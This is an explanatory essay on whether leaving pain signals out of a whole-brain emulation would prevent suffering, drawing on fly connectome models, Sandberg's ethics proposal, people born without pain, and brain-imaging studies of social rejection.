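# Suffering that remains when pain is removed from an emulated brain

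## Emulated brains and the proposal to leave pain out

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain did. To make one, researchers would record a brain's activity, map how its nerve cells connect, and run the result as software, probably with a simulated body. Popular writing often calls this mind uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a mammal's brain, but people have debated the ethics of emulation for more than a decade, because a model that reproduces everything a brain does might also reproduce what the brain's owner feels, including pain.

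In that debate, Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested building the emulation without the signals that cause pain. He had laboratory animals in mind, and the idea seems well suited to software, since an engineer could leave those signals out without using drugs or surgery. How much suffering this would prevent is partly a medical question. Some people cannot feel pain, and others feel it without minding it much. People also grieve, panic, fight for breath, itch and retch, and it is far from obvious that all of these depend on the same signals as the pain of a burn or a broken bone.

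### Where brain emulation stands in late 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction between simulation and emulation that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, down to some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Similarly, a simulation could produce the words "that hurts" without containing anything that resembles the brain activity behind the words, while a faithful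 emulation would contain a counterpart of that activity.

By this standard the field is young. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. No method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, spike by spike. Wiring maps have advanced faster than recordings, but most contain little molecular information, such as which receptors are at a given synapse (the contact point between two neurons). Most models also leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Their survey is technical, and they expressly set ethics and consciousness aside.

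*Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, lists four things any viable emulation would need: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model has all four. The closest to a model of the human brain came in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

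Emulation of the fruit fly brain is much further along. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome, or complete wiring diagram, of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A Berkeley group used it to build a model in which each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, fires on reaching a threshold and resets. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), only the connections and the number of contacts come from measurement. Another model predicted which transmitter each cell releases, and every neuron has the same threshold and time constants. The Berkeley model still predicted which cells would make a fly extend its proboscis toward sugar, and some of those predictions held when researchers activated the same cells in living flies.

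In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body and released a video in which a fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91 percent behaviour accuracy, but did not explain how he got that figure. Two days later his colleagues published a more sober technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). An event in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, activates chosen sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from brain to body, and passes their activity to controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate a walking fly. The body's movement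 changes its sensations, and the loop repeats. The team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely absent.

Eon demonstrated that a brain model built on a connectome can choose among a few ready-made behaviours in a closed loop. This is useful engineering, but it falls well short of uploading an animal. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington tested a similar argument by joining the connectome of a worm with 302 neurons to a fly's body. They trained the connecting networks by reinforcement learning, and the fly walked. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* welcomed the warning but asked for controls, such as replacing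 the worm connectome with a randomly wired network. One reviewer noted that worm circuits also produce rhythms, so the walking may not have been entirely meaningless. Eon also did not train its links in this way. Still, the experiment suggests that lifelike movement is weak evidence about the brain model behind it. Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, also rejected the uploading claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

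A larger map followed on 3 September 2026. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe the complete nervous system of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The new map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which was missing from the map Eon used. They write that a comparable model of the human brain remains out of reach.

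Within days, hobbyists had the male connectome playing video games. The software engineer Alex Wormuth connected it to the shooting game *Doom*, so that each frame stimulates the fly's sensory neurons and the resulting activity works the controls. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how, when the player takes damage, the program sends a pulse straight into two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment. That pulse changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre, according to PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*. Wormuth warned that he had no evidence of the model learning to survive longer. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) covers his next project, in which he gave a fly brain 100 dollars to trade in bitcoin and had two cells that handle unpleasant stimuli fire whenever it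 lost money.

Nobody has shown that any of these systems feels anything. Qubit assures its readers that no conscious being suffers in the fly projects, because a connectome is a map and not a living brain. That is true, but the hobbyists do run the map in a crude form, so the reassurance depends on how crude their models are, and no one has a test for that. The blogger Matt Webb looked at the hundreds of fly demonstrations then online and judged the connectome unlikely to be sentient, but admits to some moral queasiness about them in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026). Andregg concedes that nobody knows what the Eon fly experiences and says he takes the possibility seriously. His company also believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, as Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* reports, but no experiment with flies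 bears on that belief yet.

### Nociception, pain and suffering

Everyday speech uses "pain" for three things that come apart in the clinic and would come apart in an emulation.

Nociception is the detection and signalling of actual or threatened damage. It begins in sensory nerve cells called nociceptors and can occur without any feeling. When a surgeon cuts a patient under general anaesthesia, the nociceptors in the skin still fire and the patient's heart rate may rise, but the patient feels nothing.

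The International Association for the Study of Pain, the main scientific society in the field, defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with tissue damage, or resembling the experience that goes with such damage. The definition includes both a sensation and its unpleasantness, and much of what follows depends on whether medicine can remove one and keep the other. Because the experience only has to resemble that of tissue damage, the definition also covers pain without nociception. For example, a stroke that damages the brain's pain pathways can leave a person with a burning feeling in a healthy arm or leg.

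Suffering here means any felt state that is bad for the one who has it, whether or not it is pain. Psychologists use the term "valence" for how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels, and suffering in this sense includes every unpleasant state, such as toothache or dread. The word is deliberately defined broadly because if it covered only the distress that accompanies bodily injury, removing pain would be enough by definition.

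### One burn, from the skin to the cortex

Suppose a cook puts her palm on a hot pan. The bare endings of nociceptors in her skin have protein channels that open at around 43 degrees Celsius and let charged particles into the cell. If enough enter, the nociceptor fires. Two kinds of fibre carry the impulses up the arm. Thin fibres with an insulating sheath conduct at roughly 5 to 30 metres a second and produce the first sharp sting. Thinner fibres without a sheath conduct at about one metre a second, so the dull burn arrives noticeably later.

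Both kinds end in the dorsal horn, the rear part of the grey matter of the spinal cord. Local circuits there drive the muscles that pull the hand away before the cook feels anything. Other neurons there send long fibres across to the opposite side of the cord and up to the brain. Fibres that descend from the brainstem can weaken or strengthen the message in the dorsal horn. When they weaken it, a soldier may barely notice a wound until the fighting is over.

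From here the signal takes more than one route. Some of the ascending fibres run to the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, which passes the signal to the somatosensory cortex. Activity there helps the brain register where the burn is and how strong it is.

Many fibres also reach the parabrachial nucleus, a small relay in the brainstem that passes pain, itch, nausea and other alarm signals to the forebrain. In rodents, most of the long-distance neurons in the outermost layer of the dorsal horn send a branch to it. One of its main targets is the amygdala, a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe that plays a large part in learning about threats and in defensive reactions. This learning helps make the cook hesitate the next time she reaches for a pan handle.

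Two regions of cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, complete the path and receive its signals largely through the thalamus. The insula is a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain. It receives signals about the state of the body, including heartbeat, breathing, hunger, nausea, temperature and injury. Physiologists call this sensing of the body's state interoception. The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and is active in pain and in many other demanding or distressing states, including some with no bodily cause. Researchers usually associate the somatosensory cortex with the sensation of pain and the anterior cingulate cortex with its unpleasantness, but this division is rough because the insula seems to contribute to both.

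None of these regions handles only pain, and the brain has no single pain region that an engineer could leave out.

Opioids act at many points along the same route. Morphine and the body's own opioids relieve pain through the mu-opioid receptor, which sits on the endings of nociceptors in the dorsal horn and on cells in the brainstem, thalamus, amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex. Morphine therefore weakens the signal on its way up and makes whatever arrives less unpleasant. Patients sometimes say that the pain is still there but bothers them less.

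### Input removal and affect removal

A programmer could intervene at two places on the path. One method is input removal, which means silencing nociceptors or their signals so that none reach the emulated brain. The programmer could hold every nociceptor at zero, delete the ascending fibres from the spinal cord, or emulate the brain alone and never supply the input. The last option takes no effort. Eon's fly, for instance, has taste, smell, touch and vision among its inputs but no sense of injury. For input removal, the programmer needs to know only which fibres carry the signal, not what happens deeper in the brain. But the rest of the brain is unchanged, so every region that takes part in pain can still receive other inputs.

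Affect removal means disabling the brain activity that makes pain unpleasant while leaving the sensation. The cook would know that her palm was burning but would not mind. The obvious targets are the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula, the amygdala and the connections that feed them. This is much harder for the programmer, who has to find that activity and separate it from everything else the same regions do. Present methods would not supply all the necessary data either. To imitate morphine, for example, a programmer would have to know which cells carry mu-opioid receptors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopy, the standard way of mapping a connectome, barely captures receptor types.

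Wormuth's *Doom* program delivers its punishment signal by stimulating the dopamine cells directly, so the signal doesn't pass through nociceptors or sense organs. Nothing suggests that this stimulation feels bad to anyone, but if it did, removing sensory input would not change that.

### Sandberg's proposal and his principle

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. Under this principle, we should assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, we should presume that pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel too.

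Sandberg's argument for this is precautionary. He told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and have no easy way to prove it, so the sensible policy is "better safe than sorry". Evidence could override this presumption. In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he gave the example of an emulation whose internal electrical activity looks nothing like the animal's, which would suggest that the model is not close at all. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest an absence of consciousness, though he found that case more worrying.

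In the same interviews, he described the remedy for pain in slightly different ways. He spoke to Live Science of giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might be far better than real ones, because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain." It is not clear which signals he meant. If he meant signals from the body, this is input removal. But signals that correspond to pain also travel between regions of the brain, and a "pain system" might include the cortex, in which case the proposal is closer to affect removal or to both at once. The magazine's own phrase was that scientists could "bypass its pain centers", but brains are not divided that neatly.

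Sandberg worried about more than pain, so it would be unfair to read him as saying that an emulation without pain would be free of suffering. His concerns included monotonous environments, perpetual hibernation, and early scans so flawed that they yield brain-damaged emulations, which people would then have a duty to look after. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports his view that scientists should work to give their virtual subjects a high quality of life, for example by using painkillers. He also allowed that software might experience something worse than suffering. In the Ars Technica article, the journalist objects that leaving pain out assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering, but then moves on without giving the objection the longer answer it deserves.

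The objection is hard to avoid under Sandberg's own principle, because anyone who presumes that an emulated rat has the mental properties of a rat must presume that it can feel fear and thirst as well as pain.

The principle is a guide to acting under uncertainty, and it leaves open whether an emulation would feel anything. The comparison with human patients therefore assumes that an emulation of a mammal's brain, human or otherwise, is conscious and feels what the original would feel in the same circumstances. Nobody has established this, and some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that consciousness depends on living tissue. On their view, nothing below applies to software. If the assumption holds, though, the clinical evidence carries over fairly directly. When a person still suffers after losing part of the pain pathway, a faithful emulation of that person with the same part missing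 would suffer too. An unfaithful emulation might feel something else, so the evidence from patients is a much poorer guide to what it would feel.

### Four questions for each case

Each of the states in the following sections gets the same four questions.

1. What drives it? The source might be a signal in a sensory nerve, a change in the chemistry of the blood, or a thought or memory that begins in the brain itself.
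2. Does it survive input removal? People who lack working nociceptors are the closest human evidence.
3. Does it survive affect removal, or opioids? Brain operations, injuries and drugs supply the evidence here. Opioids appear alongside affect removal because they dull the unpleasantness of pain, although they also weaken the incoming signal.
4. Does it need a body? The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* makes the general point that a nervous system needs a body to sense the world and act in it. An emulation would have a simulated body, or none, and its builders would decide what signals about that body reached the brain. A state that depends on those signals is in their hands in a way that a state arising from memory is not.

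When a cook burns her palm, nociceptors in her hand cause the pain. Removing their input stops the pain, provided that the brain's own pathways are undamaged. Removing the affect leaves her with a sensation that no longer troubles her, and morphine partly does the same. The pain requires either a real hand or a program that sends the brain the signals a real hand would have sent.

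## People born without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare inherited conditions, live with something close to input removal. From birth, they feel no pain from injury anywhere in the body. According to MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, they can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold but cannot sense that a hot drink is burning their tongue. Wounds, burns and broken bones accumulate because they go unnoticed.

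The condition has several causes. Slides from the British Neuroscience Association (BNA) distinguish forms in which nociceptors never develop, such as those caused by mutations in the gene PRDM12, from forms in which nociceptors exist but do not work. A programmer could imitate either form by leaving the cells out of an emulation or by holding their activity at zero. Nagasako, Oaklander and Dworkin (2003), in *Congenital insensitivity to pain*, also discuss congenital indifference to pain, which is closer to affect removal because people feel the sensation without distress.

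### How the loss of one channel stops pain

The best-known form of congenital insensitivity to pain comes from mutations in SCN9A, the gene for the sodium channel Nav1.7. A sodium channel is a pore in a nerve cell's membrane that opens when the voltage across the membrane changes. Sodium ions then flow in and cause neighbouring channels to open, which carries an impulse along the fibre. Nociceptors rely heavily on Nav1.7, and a person who inherits a disabled copy of the gene from each parent has no working Nav1.7. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, Cox and colleagues (2006) put the mutant channels into cultured human cells and measured currents no greater than background.

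If a cook born without the sodium channel Nav1.7 put her palm on a hot pan, the heat-sensitive channels in her skin would still open, but the pain signal would fail before it reached her brain, though researchers disagree about where. She would still feel the pan's surface and some of its warmth. She would have no sense of smell, because the nerve cells in the nose also need Nav1.7.

### What these people still feel

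The neurologist Guy Leschziner interviewed Paul, a 34-year-old man who lacks Nav1.7, for *The Stuff of Superheroes* (Macmillan, 2022). Paul estimates that he has broken bones hundreds of times. As a boy, he was so frustrated when his parents would not give him crisps before dinner that he bent back his own fingers until they broke. Leschziner asked whether he also felt loss. Paul replied that he feels emotion, touch and everything else "except for pain". Several members of his family have died, including a sister who died of sepsis at thirteen months, and he told Leschziner that he knows grief well. Leschziner also had the impression that Paul suffers over unrequited love and lost opportunities.

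Paul's friend Steven, who lives in the United States, has the same condition, as did Steven's older brother. Repeated spinal fractures gradually took away the brother's use of his legs, and he could no longer hunt and fish, which he loved. He died by suicide. Leschziner tells this story second-hand, and nobody can know all the reasons for the death, but being unable to feel pain does not seem to have protected the brother from suffering.

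This evidence is anecdotal. An interview can show that at least one person without nociceptor signals says he grieves, and one credible case is substantial evidence that grief can survive the removal of that input. But an interview can't show how often such people become anxious or depressed, or whether their grief is as intense as anyone else's. There is even less evidence about fear. Paul jumped off the garage roof as a child and broke both legs. This suggests that he did not fear injury, which had never hurt him, but he may still have feared other things, such as being alone or losing his parents.

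*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared how twelve patients born without pain and people who feel pain normally respond to other people's pain. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) gives some of the details. None of the patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked, pinched or pressed them, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. When they read descriptions of painful events, such as having a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic, they rated the pain much as the comparison group did. They also recognised pain in faces about equally well. But when they watched video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, without seeing the victim's face or hearing any cries, they gave lower and more variable ratings than the comparison group and had weaker aversive reactions. Patients who scored higher for emotional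 empathy judged the pain to be greater, but the comparison group did not show this pattern.

In 2009 Danziger and two colleagues scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen controls while showing them photographs of faces in pain and body parts in painful situations (Inserm, *Peut-on partager une douleur que l’on n’a jamais éprouvée ?*). Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, reports that the insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex responded in both groups, but greater activity there went with greater bodily arousal only in the controls. The patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in regions along the brain's midline that help people take another's perspective. Danziger's team suggested that the patients were responding to the emotional meaning of what they saw, and Jarrett adds that they may have drawn on their own emotional pain,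 such as grief or exclusion.

Later authors have cited these results for opposite claims. *The Anatomy of Suffering* cites them as evidence that people born without pain have blunted responses to the pain of others, while *Pain suffering and the self*, a theoretical paper from 2024, cites such patients as people who feel distress at images of bodily damage even though they lack the sensory input. The 2006 data fit both readings, since the patients' reactions were weaker in one task and their judgements were nearly normal in the others. Distress at someone else's injury is also suffering, and some of it seems to remain in these patients. The idea that they drew on their own emotional pain assumes that they have some, but neither experiment was designed to measure their grief, anxiety or depression.

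### An active "pain matrix" without pain

A brain scan would not settle whether an emulation is suffering. The regions that respond reliably when something hurts, chiefly the thalamus, somatosensory cortex, insula and anterior cingulate cortex, are nicknamed the "pain matrix", and some researchers have treated activity there as a sign of pain. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* describes how some have even used it to infer that patients in a minimally conscious state, who cannot reliably report what they feel, can experience pain. Someone might make the same inference about an emulation.

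Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, tested this on two people without working Nav1.7 and four controls of similar age. During a scan, they pressed a tip 0.2 millimetres wide against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for one second each time, with about the force of a 47-gram weight. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pain-free pair rated the intensity of the sensation at 4.6 on average and the controls at 4.4. The controls also rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free pair felt none. Both pain-free people still showed the usual response in the pain matrix, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the matrix as a whole or in any of the four key regions they compared.

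This undermines the reverse inference from "pain activates these regions" to "these regions are active, so this person is in pain". That inference only works if little else activates the regions, but many other things do. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* describes an earlier experiment in which painful and non-painful stimuli activated similar regions, and the strength of the response depended largely on how much the stimulus stood out. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* (2026) also describes growing evidence that novelty, expectation and attention drive much of this activity.

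A comparison of two people with four controls could easily miss a real difference, so the firmer result is that the regions responded at all in people who felt no pain. In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, the neuroscientist Tor Wager objected that Salomons and colleagues had not isolated the activity that tracks pain in the controls. He argued that they should have increased the stimulus step by step and compared how activity rose in each group. Wager believes that certain patterns within the matrix are specific to pain even if the regions are not. He may be right, but a pattern specific to the pain of a hot or sharp object could not be used to detect grief or dread.

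If a programmer silenced an emulation's nociceptors and the insula and anterior cingulate cortex stayed active, the activity might reflect suffering or only a touch on the hand. Inactivity in those regions wouldn't rule out suffering either. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a person with damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides of the brain who still felt pain and was distressed by it, at times excessively. Similarly, activity in the same regions during rejection isn't enough to show that rejection hurts like an injury.

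### A woman with little pain and little anxiety

One patient seems to be an exception. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes a woman who had an operation on her thumb joint at 66. The operation is usually very painful afterwards, but she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at zero. She had a badly worn hip that did not hurt, and often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed a burn. She was also unusually calm. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. What she said about panic is more striking than her scores, because plenty of healthy people score zero on those questionnaires, which ask only about the previous two weeks.

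Her genes suggest that her calm has a cause other than the absence of pain, so her case gives less reason to think that input removal would protect an emulation from much more than pain. She lacks a stretch of about 8,000 letters of DNA near FAAH, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is an endocannabinoid, a molecule made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The missing stretch includes the start of a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. She also carries a common variant of FAAH that makes the enzyme less active. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than that of four controls, and roughly three times as much of two related molecules. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and is partly insensitive to pain.

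Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, worked out how the deletion acts. When they cut the same stretch from one of the two chromosome copies in human kidney cells, FAAH's activity fell by about half. The missing stretch normally boosts FAAH, and the RNA made from FAAH-OUT appears to block chemical tags that would shut the gene down. FAAH is active in the sensory nerve cells beside the spinal cord and in the thalamus and amygdala. In the woman's skin cells, Mikaeili and colleagues found about ten times the usual activity of the gene for BDNF, a growth factor with antidepressant effects, and much less of a receptor that removes opioids. Skin cells are a poor model of neurons, so these last findings are suggestive at best.

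The change therefore affects endocannabinoid signalling throughout her body and brain, including regions that process threat. This one chemical change most likely reduced both her pain and her anxiety, so her painlessness need not have caused her calm. Paul's grief is some evidence that painlessness doesn't generally protect people from emotional suffering. But the comparison involves only two people, and either may have had an unusual temperament anyway.

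Silencing an emulation's nociceptors would not reproduce her chemistry. To give the emulation her calm, a programmer would have to change how signals act deep inside the brain. This might also cause side effects, since she has long had memory lapses. She still has unpleasant feelings, and a single dose of morphine after a hip operation left her with severe nausea and vomiting for two days. Drugs that block FAAH have so far disappointed as painkillers in trials, so it is unclear whether changing this one enzyme in adulthood would make an ordinary person like her.

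### Extra opioids in people without Nav1.7

People born without the sodium channel Nav1.7 feel no pain, but the loss of sensory input may not be the only reason. Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015) wanted to explain why drugs that block the channel are such weak painkillers. In *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice lacking sodium channel Nav1.7*, they found that deleting the channel raises the level of enkephalin, one of the body's own opioids, in sensory neurons. *Sensory neuron–derived NaV1.7 contributes to dorsal horn neuron excitability* reports that naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, reverses much of the pain insensitivity in mice and humans without Nav1.7. *Analgesia linked to Nav1.7 loss of function requires µ- and δ-opioid receptors* reports that both the mu- and delta-opioid receptors are involved.

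McDermott and colleagues (2019) gave a simpler explanation. They used several methods, including nociceptors grown from gene-edited human stem cells, and concluded that these patients feel no pain because they lack functional nociceptors. *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans lacking the sodium channel NaV1.7* (MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues, 2021) then argued again for a failure in the spinal cord, where sensory neurons release their transmitter. Both explanations could be partly true.

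This disagreement matters less for whether an emulation would feel pain than for how well these patients model one. A programmer can silence an emulated nociceptor without opioids. If the patients' extra enkephalin, an opioid, acts only on signals entering the spinal cord, it just helps block the input, and the patients are still a fair model of input removal. If it also acts in the brain, it may mute some of their distress too, and an emulation with silenced nociceptors could suffer more than they do. Minett and colleagues reported the increase in sensory neurons, which favours the first possibility. Nav1.7 also occurs in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, thirst and stress, so its absence might change other feelings independently of pain.

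### Never having felt pain and losing it

Paul's brain grew up without pain, but an adult who volunteered for emulation would have had decades of toothache and stubbed toes. A faithful copy of that adult's brain would keep the memories, the habits of caution and the dread of being hurt. The emulation could therefore dread the return of pain, as Paul cannot, even if its programmer had made such pain impossible.

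The developing brain may also adapt to the absence of pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* offers this as a possible reason why the insula and cingulate cortex of people born without pain, such as Danziger's patients, respond to other people's pain much as anyone else's do. The study used hypnosis to dull pain in adults who had always felt it, and their brains then responded less to other people's pain. Hypnosis can also change attention and mood, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason not to assume that a brain that has lost pain will work like one that never had it.

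An adult whose spinal cord has been cut through can feel burning pain in the legs, even though no signal from them reaches the brain, and many amputees feel pain in the missing limb. Some of the amputees' pain comes from the cut ends of nerves, which an emulation would not have. But loss of input can also make the surviving circuits overactive or cause them to reorganise. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, a 2025 study, refers to such reorganisation in the cortical areas for sensation and movement. If an emulation's connections could change with experience, they might reorganise in the same way after its programmer silenced the nociceptors, and the emulation might come to feel pain that no longer depended on them. Fixing the connections would avoid this risk, but would also prevent the emulation from learning or forming lasting memories in the ordinary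 way.

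## Social rejection and grief

Paul has lacked the sodium channel Nav1.7 since birth and has never felt pain from a broken bone, yet he told his interviewer that he knows grief well. This is surprising under an influential theory that losing someone, or being shut out by a group, hurts because the brain handles the experience with some of the same mechanisms it uses for injury. Researchers call this distress "social pain". *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion* (2024) describes it as a distressing emotional experience that results from rejection, loss or social exclusion. If social pain is literally a form of pain, then removing pain from an emulation might also remove grief and loneliness.

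The psychologist Naomi Eisenberger is the theory's best-known defender. Human children depend on their carers for many years, so separation puts them in danger. Her 2012 paper *The Neural Bases of Social Pain* suggests that the social attachment system may have co-opted the pain system during evolution, "borrowing the pain signal" to prevent separation. Much of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity.

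### Cyberball

Most researchers who study rejection in a brain scanner use Cyberball, a simple computer game in which the participant and two or more other figures throw a ball to each other. The participant believes that other people control the figures, but a program controls them and at some point makes them stop throwing the participant the ball. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of 120 Cyberball studies, reports that at least 200 published papers had used the game and more than 19,500 people had played it.

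According to Scientific American, *Does Rejection Hurt?* (Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams, 2003) was the first brain-imaging study of the ball-tossing game and had 13 college students as participants. Each student had three scans. In the first, the student watched the other two "players" and was told that a technical fault made it impossible to join in. In the second, all three played. In the third, the student received seven throws, and then the other two threw only to each other for about 45 throws. Afterwards, the student filled in questionnaires about feeling excluded and distressed.

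Eisenberger and colleagues then compared brain activity during exclusion with activity during normal play. The dorsal anterior cingulate, the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex, was more active during exclusion. Students with a larger increase there also reported more distress, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 is a perfect correlation). The front of the insula was also more active, but its activity was not correlated with distress. Students with more activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex reported less distress, which Eisenberger and colleagues interpreted as this region calming the cingulate. Studies of physical pain had found a similar pattern, and the researchers concluded that social and physical pain share an anatomical basis.

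They also considered whether the cingulate was merely responding to the attention the game required. They thought this unlikely because its activity tracked distress, and because it was more active when students only watched than when they played, although playing takes more attention. This is a sensible reply, but it doesn't address surprise. The exclusion always came last and without warning, and detecting surprise is one of the functions researchers have proposed for the dorsal anterior cingulate.

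The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. With only 13 people, one or two unusual students can change a correlation a great deal. Activity tracked distress best at a spot more than a centimetre from the one that exclusion activated most. Researchers who search many points in the brain for a correlation and report the strongest tend to overestimate it.

### Photographs of former partners

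Being ignored by strangers in a ball game is a mild form of rejection, and the 2003 study did not compare it with physical pain. Kross and colleagues addressed both limitations in *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011). They recruited 40 people in New York who had gone through an unwanted break-up in the previous six months (National Geographic, 2011). In the scanner, these people looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about being rejected. The same people also felt painful heat.

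The overlap was larger than in the earlier work. Besides regions that researchers associate with the unpleasantness of pain, the photographs activated the secondary somatosensory cortex and the upper rear part of the insula, which researchers associate with pain's sensory side. Bownds (2011), in *Physical pain and social rejection*, noted that Kross and colleagues had also compared the active locations with a database of over 500 published studies and found that activity there was highly diagnostic of physical pain. If a study in the database reported activity at the most predictive location, the chance that it was a study of physical pain (the positive predictive value) was 88 percent.

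That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on which other studies are in the database. If few of them involved intense rejection, activity at these locations would predict pain very well even if rejection activated them as reliably as pain does. Edward Smith, one of the researchers, told National Geographic that the experiment was not perfect, since nobody could randomly assign people to a break-up. The lack of random assignment matters less for the comparison of heat with photographs, because each person served as their own control.

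### Telling rejection from heat within one region

Overlap on a brain scan shows only that two experiences change activity in the same region. An fMRI image is made up of small blocks called voxels, each covering a great many neurons. In the dorsal anterior cingulate, some cells respond to injury and others to expected rewards or the difficulty of a coming task. Two experiences could therefore activate different cells in the same region.

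Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, tested this possibility on 60 people with recent break-ups, 40 of whom came from the earlier experiment. Each person saw photographs of the former partner and of a close friend for 15 seconds at a time. On other trials they felt either painful heat or harmless warmth on the left forearm. They rated the heat and the photographs of the former partner about equally unpleasant, with averages of 4.07 and 4.28 on a five-point scale of negative feeling.

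Woo and colleagues then trained two classifiers, programs that learn to sort brain scans. Each classifier multiplies the activity in every voxel by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. One learned to give high scores to scans taken during painful heat, and the other to scans taken while people looked at a photo of a former partner. To check that the patterns held for new people, the researchers trained each classifier on everyone except one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each participant.

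| Choice between two scans | Pain classifier | Rejection classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Painful heat or warmth | 92% correct | 59% correct |
| Former partner or friend | 59% correct | 80% correct |
| Painful heat or former partner | 100% correct | 88% correct |

The two scores of 59 percent were not significantly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is hard to explain if the same general alarm produced both patterns. An alarm that rose with rejection should also have risen with equally unpleasant heat, and the rejection classifier should have detected it.

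Woo and colleagues trained the pain classifier to tell heat from photographs of former partners as well as from warmth, so training would have discouraged it from using any activity that heat and rejection share. They therefore ran a second test, in which they trained classifiers on one small area at a time, using only heat against warmth or former partner against friend. If an area responded to both experiences in the same way, a classifier trained on one should have worked on the other. In the dorsal anterior cingulate, a pain classifier was 85 percent accurate for pain and a rejection classifier was 71 percent accurate for rejection, but each did no better than chance on the other experience.

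Some areas did pass the test, including the striatum, the posterior cingulate and part of the temporal lobe involved in scenes and memory. None of them is a core region for processing pain. Woo and colleagues suggest that they are involved in things like context, memory and motivation. Pain and rejection may well have something in common in these areas, but it need not be the hurt itself.

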